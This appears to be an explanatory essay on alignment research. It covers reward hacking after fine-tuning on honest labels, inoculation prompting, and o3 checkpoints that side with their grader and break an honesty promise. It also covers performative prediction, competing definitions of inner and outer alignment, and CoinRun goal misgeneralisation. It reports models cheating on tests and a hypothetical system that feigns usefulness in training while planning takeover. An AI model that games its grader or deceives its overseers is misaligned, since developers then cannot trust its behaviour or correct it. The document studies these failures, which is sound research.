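In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) trained a model on data in which every final answer was honest, and the model still cheated more afterwards. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by making an exception for the wrong one. They used a *system prompt*, an instruction placed before the conversation, to urge the model to pass the tests even if this meant making such exceptions. With this prompt, the model made them 28% of the time.

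Azarbal and colleagues discarded those programs and checked the rest, which left 146 honest solutions. They then fine-tuned the model on these solutions and the written reasoning before each one, but removed the instruction to cheat. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more often than before. When they left the instruction in place during training, the rate of cheating fell.

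The reasoning seems to be responsible. Although every solution was honest, half of the reasoning passages mentioned test cases, and 32% expressed an intention to pass the tests. In one, the model noticed that a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0, and considered working around the mistake before writing a correct program. Training on this data without the instruction to cheat taught the model to think about tests unprompted.

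"Perfect labels" therefore describes only the last part of each example. The fine-tuning loss also treated every token of the reasoning as a correct answer, so it rewarded talk of passing tests even though it never rewarded cheating. It is less obvious why more of this talk would lead to more cheating, since it never did in the training data. The model may already have had a strong tendency to act in line with its reasoning.

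Training on the same solutions increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated often to begin with. In every case, removing the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it. Azarbal and colleagues did not train a model on the solutions without the reasoning, which would be the best test of whether the reasoning is the cause. They also doubt that this effect explains reward hacking in today's leading models.

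Turner, who advised the project, counts the result as evidence for his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, but its loss can match that of reinforcement learning. If acceptable answers get a reward of 1 and others get 0, the policy-gradient loss is also the log loss on the acceptable answers. A commenter made the stronger objection that training on a passage of reasoning may not strengthen the internal computation that originally produced it. Training makes the model more likely to write similar passages, but the update makes whichever changes to the network most easily raise the probability of those tokens.

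*Inoculation prompting* changes the prompt in the opposite direction. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it both habits. When they added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. The training answers were the same in both cases.

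Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. The mathematics of log loss fits this explanation. The model gives each token a score, then converts the scores to probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the prompt raises p from 1% to 90%, the slope shrinks from 0.99 to 0.1. The prompt leaves the capitals as surprising as before, so the model still learns to use them.

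The same method works for training on insecure code, which otherwise makes models behave badly in general. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, though the models still learned to write insecure code. A similar-looking prompt that didn't mention the bad behaviour did not. The protection is incomplete, because telling an inoculated model after training that it writes insecure code can still bring out the wider misbehaviour.

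Tan and colleagues' method changes the prompt but keeps the loss function and the answers the same. They say this leaves the training objective unchanged, which they count as an advantage. That isn't quite right if the objective is the average loss over a particular dataset, because the prompt is part of each input. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* combines the two experiments. A model produces answers under one prompt and trains on them under another. The model learns less cheating from a flawed reward when the training prompt is the more permissive of the two, and more when it is the less permissive.

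### Whether models respond to their grader

These results matter more if learning to cheat on tests also changes a model's wider behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and others found such a change in 2025. Training on open reward hacking made models misbehave on unrelated prompts, and inoculation prompting partly prevented this. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested a different kind of inoculation. The model was first trained on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good values, and then rewarded for cheating on programming problems with faulty tests. According to the paper's subtitle, the documents did not protect against the wider misalignment.

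Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, asked whether reinforcement learning makes models act on what they believe the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't settle this, because whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows either one behaves the same way. Stating a conflict between the two in the prompt doesn't work well either, since models often recognise it as a test. The researchers therefore fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on documents that made opposite claims from the other's about what the grader rewards, and compared their behaviour.

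They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when, according to the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and 9% of the time when those preferences were reversed. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Across 14 programming tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during the run, though the strength of the trend varied from test to test. Responses to conflicts between other parties changed little.

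This is good evidence against the idea that a trained policy never represents its reward or acts on it. It nearly meets Turner's own criterion for a *reward optimiser*, an agent that reliably chooses reward when it can either get reward or complete the task, but not both. When the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, the late version usually gave up the task. However, the documents also made honesty more prominent, which by itself seems to have reduced promise-breaking. The method can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that wants approval for some other purpose, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

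Even with this evidence, nobody could have inferred the change from the reward function. If the grader always rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader and a model that follows the developers get the same rewards, so reward alone doesn't make the updates favour either one. Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to favour following the grader because that strategy works across many different tasks. Their argument is about which habits are easiest to learn and reuse, so it depends on the tasks and the model as well as the reward.

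### Predictions that change the outcome

A model trained to predict can also alter its own data if people act on its predictions, which researchers call *performative prediction*. Suppose a model announces a probability p that customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank, and the announcement frightens people enough to make the actual probability 0.1 + 0.8p. If the model announces 20%, a run on the bank happens 26% of the time. If engineers retrain the model on those outcomes, it announces 26%, which raises the actual probability to about 31%. With repeated retraining, the announcement approaches 50%, where it matches the actual probability.

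The average log loss at that point is 0.69. Announcing a 4% chance of a run would lower it to 0.46, even though the actual probability would then be about 13%. Announcing 96% would do equally well, because it would make a run about 87% likely. Log loss rewards accurate probabilities only when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

Which of these announcements the model learns to make depends on how training treats the data. Each round of supervised retraining takes the recorded outcomes as given, so the announcement moves towards 50%. Reinforcement learning could use the same log loss, with the sign reversed, as its reward. It would try different announcements and make those followed by a low loss more likely, which would move the model away from 50% and towards either false calm or panic.

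## What the objective says about inputs outside the training data

Engineers build models to use on inputs outside the training data. A model can fit every training example and still do badly on a new input, because functions that fit the same examples can differ on other inputs. Alignment researchers sort such failures into outer and inner misalignment, but they define these terms in several incompatible ways, which differ mainly in whether "the objective" includes the training data.

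The earlier cubic curves all fit the same three points but differ at x = 3. Suppose the correct answer there is 12, and training ends at a curve that predicts 18. Its average squared error on the three training points is zero, the same as the correct curve's. Someone who takes the objective to be this average will blame the objective, because it gives a bad curve a perfect score. Someone who takes it to be squared error on every input the curve will receive will instead blame the way the curve generalised, because that objective penalises the mistake at x = 3 by 36.

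### Judging the objective function on unlimited data

Hubinger took the wider view in 2021, when he told AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, that the outer alignment problem is to align the loss function with what people want.

His 2020 forum post *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* defines outer alignment more exactly. An objective function is outer-aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, with perfect training and infinite data, has aims that people would approve of. According to a footnote, such a model has the lowest possible loss on every input it ever encounters, so "infinite data" includes the inputs it receives after training. Maximising the number of paperclips is not an outer-aligned objective, because it would be a bad aim however much data the model had.

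Hubinger uses *inner alignment* only for *mesa-optimisers*, models that search for outputs that score well on an objective of their own. His broader term, *objective robustness*, applies to any model whose apparent aim still agrees with the objective function on new inputs. *Capability robustness* means that the model is still good at achieving its apparent aim on those inputs. A delivery robot lacks objective robustness if it drives skilfully to the wrong house, and capability robustness if it falls over on the way.

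### Wentworth's argument

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, takes the objective to be the average loss over the training distribution. In *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, also from 2020, he calls an objective outer-aligned only if every system that does well in training would also do well in use, so a single counterexample makes the objective misaligned.

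His argument starts from a trained policy that behaves badly in use. If the policy has the highest possible average reward over the training distribution, the objective is misaligned, because a bad policy scores as well as any other. If it doesn't, the optimiser failed to find a better-scoring policy. So if the objective is outer-aligned, bad behaviour can come only from imperfect optimisation.

Wentworth illustrates this with evolution. Wanting birth control did not reduce the fitness of human ancestors, because they had none. It reduces fitness now, so fitness in the ancestral environment is a poor guide to fitness in the modern one, and Wentworth classes birth control as an outer failure. Masturbation was possible all along and presumably wasted a little effort. A more thorough optimiser would have removed it, so he classes it as an inner failure. (A commenter doubted the biology, since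 the habit may have health benefits.)

The argument doesn't require the system to have goals. A virus that evolved to spread among the rodents of one island may spread poorly on the mainland, even though it isn't searching for anything. The argument also covers a malicious model that behaves well in training only to misbehave later. If the objective gives this model the highest possible training reward, Wentworth again counts that as an outer failure.

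The conclusion follows from his definition, but the definition is so strict that almost no training set can meet it. For example, a cubic can fit three training points and still be wrong at x = 3. One commenter noted that an engineer could cause an outer failure by adding a 0 to every training input and a 1 to every input in use. The system could then behave well on inputs with a 0 and do anything on inputs with a 1.

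### Ngo's and Hubinger's objections

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that training environments are never identical to the real world, so under Wentworth's definition any harmful behaviour that first appears in use is an outer failure. Harmful behaviour that appears in training and survives also counts as outer, because the situations that provoked it were too rare, which is a fault in the training distribution. Almost no failures would then count as inner. Ngo thought Wentworth was choosing an objective function and an environment, while he himself was choosing only an objective function.

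Wentworth answered that an architecture can be robust to a change of environment, as methods that learn causal structure are designed to be. This is a sensible reply, but it weakens the requirement that *every* system with a good training score should do well in use, limiting it to the systems that a given architecture can produce. In a separate exchange, *Is “outer alignment” meant to be applicable in the general case?*, Hubinger agreed that a loss function is outer-aligned only relative to some class of models. He used the class of all functions for generality, though he called it obviously too large.

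Hubinger objected that he had meant the situations the model would actually face, not an average over the training data alone. A deceptive model must misbehave somewhere, and the objective function gives it a bad score there, so he always counts deception as a failure of inner alignment or objective robustness.

Wentworth replied that "infinite data" does not specify a distribution. The training environment could supply 25% of the data or 98%, and the best policy may depend on the proportion. Hubinger's side answered that, in supervised learning, a perfect model must be right on every input, however rare. That argument holds only if each input has one correct answer. Wentworth's counterexample was a medical scan that contains too little information to settle whether the patient has cancer. With unlimited data, the same scan would recur with different answers.

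For example, suppose a particular scan is equally common in the training hospital and the hospital that uses the model, but comes from a cancer patient 30% of the time in the first and 60% in the second. The forecast with the lowest log loss depends on the share of data from each hospital. It is 31% when 98% of the data come from the training hospital, and 53% when 25% do.

Even without such conflicts, the "objective function alone" has to include correct answers or rewards as well as a scoring rule. Squared error can't penalise a prediction of 18 at x = 3 until someone supplies the correct answer, 12. Hubinger's test therefore applies to a loss function together with a correct answer, or a reward, for every situation the model will meet. The test leaves out the training data, but these answers or rewards play the same role for every other input.

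In a later update to his post, Wentworth concluded that Hubinger and Ngo counted generalisation errors as inner failures, whether or not the model contained an optimiser, and excluded them from outer alignment. He restated his result in their terms, saying that outer alignment, no generalisation error and full optimisation together give an aligned system. Hubinger agreed that his definition of outer alignment excludes generalisation errors and that these can occur without an inner optimiser. But he did not accept that outer and inner alignment together cover every problem, which is why his own scheme has separate terms for robustness.

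### Scores that nobody gave

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised a problem for any definition that relies on the objective's value in new situations. He imagined an AI system that writes *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program. Programmers merge the ones they judge useful, and the system gets a reward for each merge. During training, the programmers always judge correctly. Once in use, the system builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging useless print statements.

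Shah also described a version in which the system had noticed that it was in training and wrote useful pull requests to gain trust while already planning to take over the world.

Shah gave both versions to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. Most called the failure outer misalignment when he left out the system's plan, and almost all called it inner misalignment when he included it. These answers are hard to reconcile, since the versions differ only in how much they tell the reader. People may say "outer" when a description is about training and "inner" when it is about the model's reasoning, or they may have assumed there was no deception unless Shah mentioned it. Shah presented the quiz as informal, and the researchers changed their minds quickly once they discussed it.

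Whether the failure is inner or outer depends on what "the objective" means. If it means how useful a programmer would judge a pull request to be, the useless statements should score badly, and the failure is inner. If it means the chance that a person will press the merge button, the farms score extremely well, and the failure is outer. The two gave the same rewards during training, and no programmer ever judged a pull request from a farm, so we can't tell from the records which one was the objective. Someone has to decide what the programmers would have said, and under what conditions.

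A programmed loss largely avoids this problem. If a game's code awards ten points for touching a coin, it does so wherever the coin is. A second model trained to imitate human ratings can also score any text, although a person might have given a different score.

Even a reward function written as a program may not be well defined over the whole world. Hubinger concedes this, and says that outer alignment starts to break down as a concept in such cases. In another forum discussion, one participant proposed +1 for winning at tic-tac-toe and −1 for losing as an example of a reward that captures exactly what its designer wants. The other replied that it fails Hubinger's test outside an idealised game, because a machine that endlessly shows itself a winning board would also score perfectly.

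Correct labels don't remove the ambiguity either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent trained on labels that are always correct. The agent may learn to predict the correct label or the label the human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, and they differ only on cases that would fool the engineer.

Shah considered classifying failures by the feedback the system actually received. A failure would be outer if the feedback on the training data was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the system generalised poorly from it. The classification then depends on what "good feedback" means. If it means rewarding useful outputs, both versions of the pull-request failure are inner. If it means rewarding useful outputs only when the system produced them for good reasons, the version with the secret plan is outer, because the programmers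 rewarded a trick. Many real failures would also involve a little bad feedback and a little bad generalisation, with no obvious line between outer and inner.

Shah therefore prefers using the distinction for planning rather than diagnosis. Developers would decide what counts as good feedback, build a process that provides it, and then look for new situations in which the system would act badly. They could add those situations to the training data or change the architecture. He suggests talking directly about feedback quality, the data distribution, and information the model has that its overseers lack.

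### Whether an unseen score can affect the model

One of Shah's readers thought it silly to classify a model's failures by the scores it would have received in situations that never came up in training. We often know what those scores would have been, because we can run the code or ask the raters, but they have no influence on the final model.

The values an objective assigns to inputs outside the training data have no effect on the result of a finished training run. Gradient descent uses the slope of the loss only at training inputs, and reinforcement learning uses only the rewards the policy received. A commenter on Wentworth's post mentioned a grid world whose reward function gives +100 for walking into lava. If no training level contains lava, changing +100 to −100 produces exactly the same agent, given the same random seed.

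Another comment described mazes in which every exit door is red during training but some are blue later. A reward for reaching red objects is outer-misaligned by Hubinger's test, while a reward for reaching the exit passes. If the training mazes contain no other red objects, both rewards give identical scores and produce identical agents, so the classification doesn't explain what caused either agent's behaviour. The developer can still use it to predict the effect of adding mazes with blue exits to the training data, since only the reward for reaching the exit would teach the agent to reach exits of either colour.

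The claim no longer holds if training continues while people use the system, because a new situation then becomes a training example. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo would blame a lasting failure in this case on the rewards developers chose during use if a few corrections are enough to change the system's goals, and on earlier training or the inductive bias if the goals resist thousands of corrections. He doesn't say where the line falls between 10 and 100,000 updates, but he notes that good feedback is of little use if the system can disable human control in a handful of steps, before the feedback takes effect.

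Scores can also affect a system that consults its scoring rule when it plans, as Davis's imaginary embezzler does. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if such a planner's estimate of reward is biased, making it better at predicting the world can make it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

A grading rule can also affect a model less directly, through text. A language model can train on a description of how its grader would score a situation the model has never been in, as in the experiments with documents about reward hacking. The effect comes from the description rather than the score, since a false description would work just as well. But if developers publish accurate accounts of how they grade, changing the grading rule will change those accounts, and training on them may change the model.

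Scores on unseen inputs can still be useful to people who test a model. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner notes that developers who want a robust way to grade a system don't also have to train it on that grade.

### Moving the coin

The standard experiment on this subject uses CoinRun, a video game with a programmed reward, so the scores for behaviour outside the training data are known. A character starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth ten points and is the only source of points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on varied levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place.

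The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same rewards in every training level, and the agents had learned to go right. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but appears to pursue the wrong goal. The coin still had some effect on the agents, which missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't detect it would have.

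Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. A reader of an earlier account estimated from its graph that 2% cut the failures to about a third, but also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share grew. The reward function stayed the same, so the improvement came from the change in levels.

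Agents trained in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner learned to go to the corner. When the cheese was moved around within a region near the corner, they still relied on location until the region was quite large. Variety in the training levels therefore helped most when it separated the cheese from the corner.

Agents in another maze earned a reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line. In the test, they had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. Excluding runs where the red line blocked the way, they chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designer cared about shape or colour, and "reach the yellow line" doesn't specify which. Even with a programmed reward, the designer may need to make another decision before applying it to a new object.

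Langosco and colleagues also found that two parts of an agent can learn different things from the same rewards. Their training method pairs the policy with a *critic*, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers let the character pass through that wall, the policy kept moving right in all 114 cases. The critic had apparently learned to assign high value to the wall, while the policy had learned to move right. There may therefore be no single answer to what goal the agent learned. The experiments also don't show that these agents searched for ways to achieve any goal.

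### Making the deciding cases count

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out when rare levels can fail to correct such an agent. They call a level *distinguishing* if pursuing the wrong goal there can reduce reward. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and one training level in a thousand is distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal then loses at most 0.001 on average. If training can stop at any agent whose average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may stop at this one. If instead 90% of the levels in use are distinguishing, and the agent loses more than 0.5 in each, its average reward falls short by more than 0.45.

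This result shows that such an agent is possible, but not that training will produce it. In CoinRun, 2% of levels made a large difference, even though an agent that ignored the coin in those levels would have lost at most 2% of the total reward.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against an adversary that chooses the levels with the highest *regret*, the gap between the agent's reward and the best reward possible in that level. An agent that can recognise every level could in principle have zero regret in all of them. An agent within 0.01 of that ideal has a regret of at most 0.01 in every level, and therefore in any mixture of levels. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary maximises regret by choosing levels where the cheese is away from the corner.

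In grid-world tests, existing versions of this method resisted goal misgeneralisation better than random sampling of levels, though they sometimes failed. The guarantee also assumes that the adversary can produce the deciding levels and that the reward is correct in them. A programmed game can provide a correct reward, but human raters may not.

Another approach is to ask a person which reward is right. *Alignment can improve generalisation through more robustly doing what a human wants* describes a CoinRun agent that forms two candidate rewards, both consistent with its labelled levels. The agent shows the person one high-scoring image for each candidate, and a single answer supplies a score that the training levels had left open.

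*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method for predicting how agents will behave in unfamiliar environments from how they were trained. It reports that the predictions fit well for agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 such environments. These agents are not language models, whose earlier training on text gives them many more ways to generalise.

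Evidence on language models is less clear. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* reports a conjecture that InstructGPT, an early chat model, answered questions about committing crimes because of goal misgeneralisation rather than a badly specified reward. Shah's problem applies here too, because testing the conjecture would require knowing how the raters would have scored such answers.

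More recent experiments change the training text, much as Langosco and colleagues moved the coin. Tan and colleagues trained on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and changing only the training prompt changed which of the two habits carried over. Højmark and colleagues' 2026 experiment on versions of o3 is closer to CoinRun, because it separated what the grader rewarded from what the developers wanted. Their documents also gave the model new beliefs, so the experiment shows how the model responds to a described conflict, but not which goal it would have pursued without the description.

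### What each definition tells a developer to repair

The definitions give different diagnoses of the same CoinRun agent.

| Definition | Diagnosis | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's 2020 post | Objective robustness failed, since the reward is right wherever the coin is | The levels or the inductive bias |
| Wentworth's original post | Outer misalignment, since running right gets full marks in training | The levels |
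| Ngo, by cause | Inner misalignment, since the rewards in training were correct | The inductive bias |
| Shah, by feedback | Poor generalisation from good feedback | More varied levels or the inductive bias |

In his exchange on the general case of outer alignment, Hubinger uses the terms more loosely. He puts the loss function and the environment under outer alignment, and the architecture, optimiser and inductive bias under inner alignment. The choice of levels then falls under outer alignment, so a developer could look at different parts of the system depending on which of his usages they follow.

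Moving the coin in a few levels of the experiment separated it from the end of the level, which raising its value from ten points to a hundred would not have done. No change to the rewards in the original levels could have taught the agent to prefer the coin to the end of the level, because the coin was always there. Ngo's definition by cause fits this result poorly because it compares incorrect rewards with inductive biases and leaves out the choice of situations.

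For other failures, the developer should start by changing the loss or the feedback. A paperclip maximiser, for example, needs a different reward. But Boge, in *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, describes how COMPAS, software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, inherited racial bias from past court decisions, and he traces the fault to the data rather than to an unsuitable loss function. In Shah's pull-request system, better instructions to the programmers would change nothing if they had already judged every training case correctly. The developer would have to add new cases or change what the programmers can check, for example by letting them check the system's reasons.

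Some of the cases that would show which goal a system has learned can't safely be included in training, and Yudkowsky argued that this is true of the ones that worry him most. Simulating an AI takeover may help, unless the system can tell the simulation from the real thing. It could then achieve a perfect training average by behaving well in every simulation, and still behave badly in a real case. Developers would have to rule out unintended goals by changing the inductive bias or examining the system's reasoning directly, as they did with more data for CoinRun.
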